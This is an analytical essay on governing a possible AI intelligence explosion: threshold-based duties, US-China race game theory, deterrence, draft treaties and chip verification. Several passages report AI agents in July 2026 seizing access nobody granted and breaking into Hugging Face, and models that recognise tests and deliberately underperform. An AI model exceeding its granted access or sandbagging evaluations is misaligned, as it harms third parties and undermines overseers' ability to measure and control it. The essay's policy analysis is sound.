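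They doubt that anyone can base policy on the probability of a catastrophe. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Nobody can do either for an AI takeover, so forecasts differ by orders of magnitude. They call such a takeover a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements all but ruled it out. But the astronomers could keep measuring because they knew the date of the possible impact, whereas no one knows when a leap in AI might happen.

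Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restrictions on principle, because they think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also think that limiting who can build powerful AI, through licences or bans on freely downloadable models, would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If a few companies supplied everyone, a single flaw could affect all their customers at once.

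They prefer resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can absorb it when it comes. Much of what they recommend would help whatever happens to AI:

- funding research on risks and hiring technical experts into government
- requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more, and protecting whistleblowers
- building early warning systems and requiring reports of incidents
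- helping defenders, such as people who maintain important software, to adopt AI

They would cautiously add measures that spread AI more widely, such as releasing models openly. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and that compromise is unlikely to remove the conflict. So they ask policymakers to stay ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

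The problem of lead time also applies to that advice. A government that has spent years encouraging open models cannot recall them, and if it needs five years to change course, being ready will not help with a leap that takes one year. Resilience is a good policy if their forecast is right, but in case it is wrong, governments also need to decide beforehand what would make them change course and what they would then do.

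The events of July 2026 also count against parts of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that systems must behave well in minor tasks before anyone gives them access to important ones, and that accidents mainly hurt the places where safety is lax. OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, and the victim was another company. But ordinary computer security might have stopped the agents, which would fit the essay's argument.

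Narayanan and Kapoor have kept answering their critics. In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and published a guide that addressed misunderstandings and compared their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. They state their disagreement with premise 3 most sharply in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, where they deny that any capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". In May 2026, writing about whether AI called for extraordinary government intervention, they urged readers not to skip "the hard work of AI governance". By August they had also found that agents still failed at open-ended research.

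*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the original essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. A better test is how fast organizations hand consequential work to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of that kind when they wrote the essay, and they named the adoption rate as a figure to watch. A sharp rise would undermine part of their case for patience. However, an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory could begin before any other organization had adopted the systems involved.

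### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the "evidence dilemma" in February as a choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The UN's scientific panel warned of the same dilemma in July. Kapoor helped write the February report and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so even people who disagree about superintelligence recognize the problem. Its writers deliberately recommended no policy.

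Evidence about AI's dangers comes slowly. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. They keep much of what they know private, and their internal models are often more capable than the public ones. Companies that spend longer on safety tests risk losing customers to less careful rivals. The best systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years.

The report itself shows how quickly evidence ages. It used research published before December 2025 and judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face came about seven months later. The judgement may still have been right, because the report defined loss of control as a situation with no clear way back, and people stopped the agents involved. But a government that had delayed making rules because of that judgement would have had very little warning.

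### Duties that begin at a threshold

A middle course is to build institutions and measurements now and agree on duties that begin only when AI reaches a capability threshold, as the leaders who signed September's appeal hoped to explore. This would shorten the delay that makes premise 3 plausible, because governments would do the slow work of negotiating before the leap. Once it began, they would only have to test a model and apply what they had agreed. In the example of a one-year leap, a treaty that took effect three months after the first sign could help for the remaining nine.

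Companies already make voluntary promises of this kind, which Bengio and colleagues call "if-then commitments". Under OpenAI's framework in 2025, a model with "high" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI needed extra safeguards. If a model reached "critical" ability, the company would halt further development until its safeguards met a stricter standard. The same year, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They added safeguards without waiting for proof that they would, in effect accepting a burden of proof that international law does not impose.

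Conditional duties partly answer each objection. If the dangerous ability never appears, few benefits are lost, which answers much of Sunstein's worry. Governments can sign without agreeing on the probability of extinction. They can also revise the thresholds as the technology changes, if they write a simple procedure for doing so. The preparations overlap with what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although a duty to stop development would still be the kind of restriction they distrust.

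Other proposals focus on preparation. In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) praised ideas about automated AI research from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. He compared them to giving the AI industry "pedals and sensing systems", so that it could slow down or change course in a crisis. The sensing systems are far from finished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026) calls for research on better ways to assess the risk of losing control and on secure facilities for testing.

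A threshold must also be low enough to leave time to respond. Suppose that some dangerous ability doubles every four months, and that testing a model and installing safeguards takes eight. The ability doubles twice in that time, so the duties must begin at a quarter of the dangerous level. If progress became ten times as fast, the ability would double twenty times in eight months, and the duties would have to begin at roughly a millionth of the dangerous level, where almost any program would trigger them.

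So thresholds for particular dangers work only while progress is fairly steady. To deal with a leap, governments would also need a threshold for the acceleration of AI research, such as the one in Anthropic's safety policy, and it would have to trigger duties before research had sped up much.

### If nobody can measure the threshold

A conditional rule works only as well as the test that activates it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Testers also cannot foresee everything that users will try. Models can score so high on a test that it no longer measures further progress, as happened with some of Anthropic's tests.

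If a test misses a dangerous ability, the duty never begins. That could be worse than having no rule, because officials who trust the test may stop looking for other signs. If a test reports a danger that isn't there, it delays useful products, and companies will press governments to raise the threshold. If the result is unclear, each side can interpret it as it likes. Negotiators would have to decide in advance what happens in such cases, as when METR thought it plausible, but not certain, that Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold.

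Regulators could instead measure computing power, which is easier because they can count it fairly accurately and it does not depend on how a model behaves during testing. But it is a poor guide to danger now that developers can improve models without larger training runs. A government could use computing power to decide which models to examine closely, then let the examiners decide which duties apply.

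The parties to an agreement could also decide in advance who bears the uncertainty, for example by making the duties apply unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. Druzin and colleagues cite a precedent in a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic. States that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report scientific studies showing that the dumping would not endanger people or marine life. General international law does not reverse the burden of proof, but states can do so by treaty. An AI developer, however, may have no reliable way to show that a model lacks an ability, so a strict version of the rule could stop harmless models along with dangerous ones.

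## Why international rules, and what would they say?

Governments need international rules mainly to limit how fast anyone develops AI. A country can on its own require safety tests, incident reports and outside audits. But if it slows its own laboratories, it may only hand the lead to a rival. That fear is the main support for the argument's fourth premise, that no state can deal with a leap alone. The fifth premise, that useful measures exist with acceptable drawbacks, is more plausible for some measures than for others. Inspectors could probably count large stocks of AI chips, but nobody yet knows how they would recognize a laboratory where AI had begun to improve itself with little human help.

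### Two countries and one choice

Suppose that the United States and China each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The winner of the race gains 10 points and the other country loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing also brings a risk that people lose control of the AI, in which case each country loses 100 points, whichever one built it. That risk is 5 per cent if one country races and 10 per cent if both do, because rivals take less care. These figures are only illustrative. The table gives each country's expected points, with the United States first.

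| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| United States races | 5, −15 | −10, −10 |

If China holds back, the United States gains 5 points by racing and nothing by holding back. If China races, the United States loses 10 points by racing and 15 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in either case, and the same is true for China. So each races and loses 10 points, although both would have preferred to hold back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

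Verification can make an agreement hold. Without it, a country that secretly breaks its promise gains 5 points. Suppose a country caught cheating loses 10 points instead, because its rival starts racing too. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three, so inspectors would not have to be perfect. But if winning were worth 50 points, as it might seem to someone who expects superintelligence to dominate the world, inspectors would have to catch more than four cheats in five. The more firmly a government believes in a decisive leap, the better the inspections it will want before it signs. Inspectors would also have to catch the cheat while the other country could still respond, and a sudden leap might leave no time for that.

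The table changes if governments judge the danger differently. A government that sees no risk of losing control gets zero whether both countries race or both hold back, so it gains nothing from a deal. President Trump's public statements come close to this position. If the risk is 15 per cent when one country races and 20 per cent when both do, racing alone loses 5 points. Neither country then wants to race unless it expects the other to, and each needs reassurance more than threats. If joining the race would add more than 10 percentage points to the risk, a government does better to hold back even if its rival races.

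American companies compete with one another as well as with China. A writer on the blog Continuations thinks that each company gains less and less from racing because customers are years away from absorbing what current models can do, but that none can slow down alone without losing its position. National law could end the race among American companies.

### Is there a race?

Some writers deny that the United States and China are racing. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology, so Washington is wrong to picture a contest with one finish line and one victor. If that is right, winning is worth little. In the example above, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the prize falls below 5 points.

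Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also found little sign that China was racing to superintelligence. They did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They noted that the US government had let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which does not look like the policy of a government set on winning. They fear that American talk of a race will push China into one.

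Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, though, and a country can catch up without trying to win a race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a plan for a treaty, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they support the fourth premise better than the idea of a race does, because they hold even if Beijing has no interest in superintelligence.

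### Three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues warned that a country racing to superintelligence might be overtaken, because at most one country can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Spies might also make any lead short-lived.

The race might also lead to war. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and governments often misjudge what it can do, so two rivals could each expect to win a fight. Leaders might fear that a rival's AI was about to locate their nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such systems, but a false fear could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They would worry more if the rival's AI were visibly going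 through an intelligence explosion, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

The danger they consider new is that people could lose control of AI altogether. Developers who race have less time for safety research and more reason to keep secrets, and the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each independently have a 90 per cent chance of recognising that a system is too dangerous to build, the chance that at least one builds it is 65 per cent.

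Only some of these dangers favour a treaty. A country that fears losing the AI race may want a deal if it is behind, but may speed up its own development if it is ahead. War or loss of control over AI would hurt the winner as well as the loser, so both sides have a reason to negotiate to prevent them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that the United States should build a healthy lead, then use part of it to work on safety and negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States succeeded, and that an American government would care about safety once it was ahead. Katzke and Futerman make a more general objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). People want to race because they think superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but the same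 belief implies that rivals would have reason to stop them by force and that losing control of the system would be disastrous. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that even if a country avoided both dangers and won, its own democracy could be at risk.

### Deterrence instead of a treaty

A government can believe that superintelligence would be decisive and dangerous, and still prefer threats to a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worked out the best-known version of this policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their strategy has three parts:

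1. Deterrence: each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that sought dominance, with anything from secret cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
2. Nonproliferation: governments would track advanced chips and protect models from theft, so that terrorists and small hostile states could not get them.
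3. Competitiveness: each country would adopt AI in its economy and armed forces, and make its own chips in case a crisis over Taiwan cut off the supply.

Hendrycks and colleagues take loss of control seriously and compare an unrestrained AI race to a global game of Russian roulette. But they think that voluntary pauses by companies cannot stop states from competing, and that sabotage is easy enough for the threat of it to be a deterrent already.

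Deterring a rival from building a superintelligence would be harder than deterring a nuclear attack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards from its submarines. A state that wanted to stop a superintelligence would have to act before the project succeeded, relying on reports from its spies. An intelligence explosion that ran through software alone might look from outside like normal activity at a data centre, so the state could strike too late, or strike a rival that was doing nothing unusual. Rendall and colleagues also find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and a strike on a data centre could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

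Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping the system stable through agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what happens in them. Much of this would require an agreement, and a treaty also needs transparency most. They want to make chips at home and to track them, but the first aim works against the second, because governments can track chips most easily while a few companies make nearly all of them.

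### Three draft treaties

Campaigners and researchers have drafted treaties that governments have so far only discussed. Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote the earliest of three detailed drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other draft is by Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute that Yudkowsky founded.

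| Draft | What it restricts | How members check | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Training above 10^24 operations; AGI and superintelligence at any scale | Governments report their large stocks of chips; rules for outside investigators come later | Each government, until members negotiate an agency |
| Draft published with If Anyone Builds It | Training above 10^24 operations; research on better AI methods and chips | Members gather chips at declared sites under constant monitoring; inspectors can demand access | A new agency; as a last resort, any member, by force |
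| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations; research that leads towards superintelligence | Members track chips, monitor their use, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers | A council led by the United States and China, with sanctions and, if needed, disruption |

All three drafts ban training above the same amount, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The ban would therefore cover models well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about four times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

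The drafts differ on existing models. Miotti would ban the possession and use of any system above the limit, so companies would have to withdraw products that people already rely on. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current models and stop only the training of new ones above the limit. That would be much less disruptive, but existing models that can hack would remain available, as would AI systems that already do a good deal of research. The continued use of those research systems is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research too.

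Miotti left most of the institutions and procedures to later negotiations. Members would set up a hotline, meet every year to review the limits, and hold regular drills to show that they could halt a training run quickly. They would also promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty contains a similar promise about disarmament, but the nuclear powers that signed it still have their weapons.

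The draft published with the book is the most detailed. Its main provisions would work as follows:

- Members have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site.
- A developer that plans a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must report it first and give inspectors its training code. It can go ahead if the agency does not object within 30 days.
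- If most of a 15-member council agrees, inspectors can demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.
- The agency's head can tighten the limits at once in an emergency, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The last provision is meant to address the fear that a treaty would be too slow to respond to a leap in AI capability. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the new council, but no veto. It is hard to imagine the United States or China letting a majority order inspectors into its laboratories. Scher and colleagues address this by starting with a council of only those two countries, whose consent matters most, and by supporting each one's own efforts to check on the other. Other governments would then have to accept rules they did not write.

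### Force as the last resort

A treaty against superintelligence has to deal with countries that refuse to join. The draft published with the book would let any member act against any country, member or not, on credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before turning to sabotage or military strikes. They would promise not to treat another member's measured action as aggression, and the council would review each action afterwards.

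This resembles the threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*, with rules about when to carry it out. The rules might prevent some mistakes, since an accused country could first invite inspectors. But each member would judge the evidence for itself, and a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to the rules. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the drafters appeal to the UN Charter's right of self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. If the model might kill everyone, a government may not care much about the law, but the country it targets may have nuclear weapons.

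Leaving would be difficult too. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and either surrender its large groups of chips or disable them under supervision. One precedent the drafters had in mind was North Korea, which joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, left, and built a bomb. A government that foresaw these exit terms might prefer never to join.

### What the drafts would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful advances in AI and the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, hurt companies and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable, and they do not expect anyone to solve the problem of AI's goals in time. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably accept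 testing and reporting but reject a ban that might last for decades.

They consider the plan technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but say there is no political will for it. They repeated both judgements in the July 2026 version. They also warn that advances in AI could make the plan less effective. For example, if the research ban failed and software kept improving threefold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues assumed, then after four years a permitted run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 81 times as much computation today. To hold abilities steady, the agency would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.

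Others ask for a slower pace instead of a halt. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed in July that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence permanently, but they do think people can be better prepared for it.

### Demands to limit self-improvement

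In September 2026 campaigners focused on recursive self-improvement (RSI). The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which AI Safety Connect wrote with two other groups during the UN General Assembly, asks governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely". Its signatories argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap.

The signatories objected that companies set, measure and judge their own limits. They wanted governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that outsiders could verify, and to open negotiations on it at once. They also asked for:

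- an authority that could make developers prove the safety of their strongest systems, including those they use only internally
- auditors who choose their own tests and publish the results without asking the company
- fast public reporting of serious incidents, and an international ability to shut systems down

The authority's power over internal systems would correct a weakness in the leaders' appeal of the same week, which concentrated on tests before deployment.

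Brakel (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, where he directs policy, urged countries to press their own companies to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) immediately. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had already asked for this. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in technology that can verify what computer hardware is doing, because the United States and China could make a deal only once each could check the other.

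Thousands of AI company employees have also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an article critical of pausing. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", as quoted by the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. Companies need a lawful mechanism because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. After the hacking incidents in July, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models. Each decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and both largely did so after strengthening their safeguards.

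There is no consensus on which signs of RSI should trigger closer monitoring or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project that aims to identify such signs. Negotiators could therefore agree that RSI is dangerous and still not know what to limit.

### What inspectors could check

The more optimistic writers on verification start with hardware. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues propose tracking each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. To find the chips that companies have already bought, they would rely on sales records, electricity use, intelligence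 agencies and informers.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, while chips answering users' questions need to exchange much less. The agency could therefore limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would slow training more than ordinary use. The distinction between the two is becoming less clear, because some training now consists largely of having a model answer questions and rewarding the good answers. The agency could also ask operators to declare their work, then rerun a sample of it on its own machines and compare the results.

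Secret projects are a harder problem. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, would need about two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations. A thousand of them, worth about $31 million, would need less than two weeks. With cooling, they would use roughly as much electricity as a large office building, so they would be hard to find by satellite. A government that hid a thousand chips during the first 120 days could break the limit whenever it liked, unless someone reported it. This is why the drafters would offer asylum to informers and their families.

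Better algorithms are even harder to police, because a researcher can have an idea without buying anything. The draft published with the book would ban research that improves frontier models, makes training possible on ordinary computers or produces better chips. It would also ban teaching or publishing this work. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. The drafters cite David Luan, who then led an Amazon AI laboratory and estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing power to develop a frontier model. Monitoring 150 people is feasible, but AI systems now do some of the research, and inspectors cannot interview every copy of a model.

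The research ban would also be the hardest part to defend in a free society. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy was constitutional. Research on AI methods is far more widespread than bomb design was, and much of it also serves medicine and ordinary software.

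Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions can last, because in the long run better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research and in sharing the results, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so this kind of cooperation needs little trust and no inspectors. It would help only if somebody found a reliable safety method and developers in a hurry used it.

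Telling recursive self-improvement from ordinary research assistance may be the least developed part of verification. Almost every AI developer now uses AI to write code, and no physical sign shows when people stop directing the work. A regulator could measure the share of research that AI completes with only high-level supervision, as Anthropic has done for itself, but a company could stay under any limit by having an employee approve each step without reading it. The regulator could instead limit how much computing power a company's agents spend on AI research. It could check this in the company's records, but companies would object that the records reveal their methods, and engineers could label the work as something else. METR needed eleven weeks to study Anthropic's pace, and its estimate still ranged widely even though the company cooperated, which a foreign inspector could expect much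 less of.

### Chips and uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, and the comparison is sound in several ways. Both are expensive, both pass through a small number of factories, and a country needs a great deal of either for the most dangerous uses. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for nuclear material, visit declared sites and can ask for access at short notice. A similar agency could do the same with chips and data centres. States can also set up the inspectorate before the main treaty. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than a decade before the non-proliferation treaty gave it its best-known job.

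But the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes. A thief can also copy a finished model in hours, which is impossible with uranium. Millions of people have good reasons to use AI chips, but a country has few innocent reasons to make weapons-grade uranium. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* adds that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor, and that controls on supply may not hold. Within a year of Washington restricting sales of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making some of the chips that the controls were meant to block.

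The politics also differ. IAEA inspectors mainly check countries that have given up nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers choose which of their own sites to offer, but an AI agency would have to inspect the two leading powers first. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors verify it. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating. Inspection powers can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

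Nuclear inspection has also had failures that the world survived. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the non-proliferation treaty and built weapons. The drafters of the AI treaty published with the book consider a single superintelligence about as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they cannot tolerate even one such failure. People who fear a slower or smaller leap can settle for inspections that catch most violations.

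### A standards body without inspectors

Trager (2026), who helps lead an Oxford research programme on AI governance, wrote in Foreign Affairs on 3 December that he saw very little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. He thinks Washington and Beijing each believe they must outdo the other. Vinge drew a fatalistic conclusion from much the same rivalry, but Trager looked for an institution that could work despite it.

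His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. G7 leaders created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty. It examines whether each country's laws and regulators are adequate, but sends no inspectors to banks. Countries that fall short go on a grey or black list, and banks then avoid blacklisted countries for fear of huge fines. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

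An AI version of the money-laundering body would write common safety standards for governments to put into their own laws. Trager suggests that these could ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict oversight and only if people can stop it. The body could read each country's laws to see whether it had complied. Members would refuse to trade AI technology with countries that do not comply. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, for example, and South Korea could withhold memory. He thinks governments could set the body up within months and update its rules quickly, as the money-laundering body updated its own within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

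This fits what governments have been willing to do better than any of the draft treaties, and it would give countries outside the race some influence over it. Other experts also expect strict rules to spread through trade. El Cronista's *UN* reports that speakers at an AI Safety Connect event in New York in September argued that companies will follow the strictest standard because training a separate version of a frontier model for each jurisdiction costs too much.

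Trade gives members less power over the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Banks obey the money-laundering lists because they need access to dollars, and no AI supplier could easily threaten the United States in the same way. China is learning to make its own chips. Trager expects both countries to join if their trading partners do, which is plausible as long as they give up little by complying. He also proposes that the body collect data from companies that rent out computing power and from leading developers that agree to share information. Without such data, a government could get a good rating for exemplary laws even if it exempted its own military laboratory from them.

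## Does the argument distract from harms AI does now?

Warnings about a singularity do not seem to make people care less about the harm AI already does through discrimination, fraud, unsafe advice and intrusion into computer systems. It is harder to tell whether the warnings have drawn government money or time away from work on those harms, because few researchers have tried to measure that. Critics who say the warnings distract from present harms usually also say that they serve the companies that issue them and lead governments to the wrong rules. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, since a company might, for example, profit from a warning that distracted nobody.

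### The complaint about attention

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, called belief in a coming singularity "irresponsibly distracting". He saw it as a worry for rich societies that forget the 2.2 billion people without safely managed drinking water, and he considered climate change the larger threat. He also argued that saying superintelligence "could" develop means only that the idea contains no contradiction, which is equally true of the claim that you could be the first immortal human. He would take the possibility seriously if something in computer science made it even remotely plausible, but he thought existing machines had the intelligence of an abacus.

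The comparison with drinking water counts equally against work on biased hiring software, so it is a poor reason to prioritize one kind of AI risk over another. Floridi's demand for evidence was fair, and there is now more evidence that AI does a growing share of the research on its successors. His own theory is also less comforting than he thought. He holds that machines now act successfully without being intelligent, which would mean they don't need intelligence to break into a computer.

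Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models, answered the open letter of March 2023 through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They wrote that the signatories worried about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored that companies were already exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, flooding the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. They accepted some of the letter's proposals, such as tools for marking synthetic media, but thought fear and hype overshadowed these proposals.

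Gebru and her co-authors also objected to language that treats AI as an agent, because its builders are accountable for what it does. Their point is still useful after the summer of 2026, when it was easy to say that "agents" had broken into Hugging Face and to forget that OpenAI had designed the test and the barriers around it. But builders can be responsible for a system they can no longer control.

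In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Price and Connelly (2023), who had both helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Nature and the Machines* that people can worry about two things at once, and that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss a risk that many leading scientists took seriously. They noted that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers estimated the real risk at about 1 in 100. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI, they suggested the standard of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights.

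The shuttle example is a good reason not to dismiss a danger because it is inconvenient, but it does not answer the complaint that the singularity draws attention away from harms AI does now. A committee with a single day for hearings has to choose its witnesses, even if each member worries about both present and future harms. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that research funding and attention are limited (reported in Sætra and Danaher, 2023, *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*).

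### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with different participants in each. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

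Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

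The table shows the average change in ratings among people who read about existential threats. Asterisks mark changes that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
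| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about it, and in the first study it also made them more worried about immediate harms. Only the second study showed any sign of distraction: people thought immediate harms would matter slightly less. That result just missed statistical significance after correction and did not recur in the larger third study. However, the third study had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect limited to Britain.

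People in every group of the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. So the strong version of the complaint, that talk of doom makes the public forget about bias and lost jobs, has little support. But the experiment tested the effect of reading a few headlines once, not years of coverage. The ratings also don't show how people would divide a limited budget, since they could rate every harm as serious.

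Warnings of extinction may not even be an effective way to alarm people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more readily. Campaigners who want limits on superintelligence therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

### What governments spent their time on

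Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise, legislators' time and regulators' priorities. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also treats the effect on institutions as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide documented social and environmental harms.

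*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the German group AlgorithmWatch, reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to research on AI safety. This would show that safety research drew money away from work on discrimination only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work. They might instead have funded something unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets.

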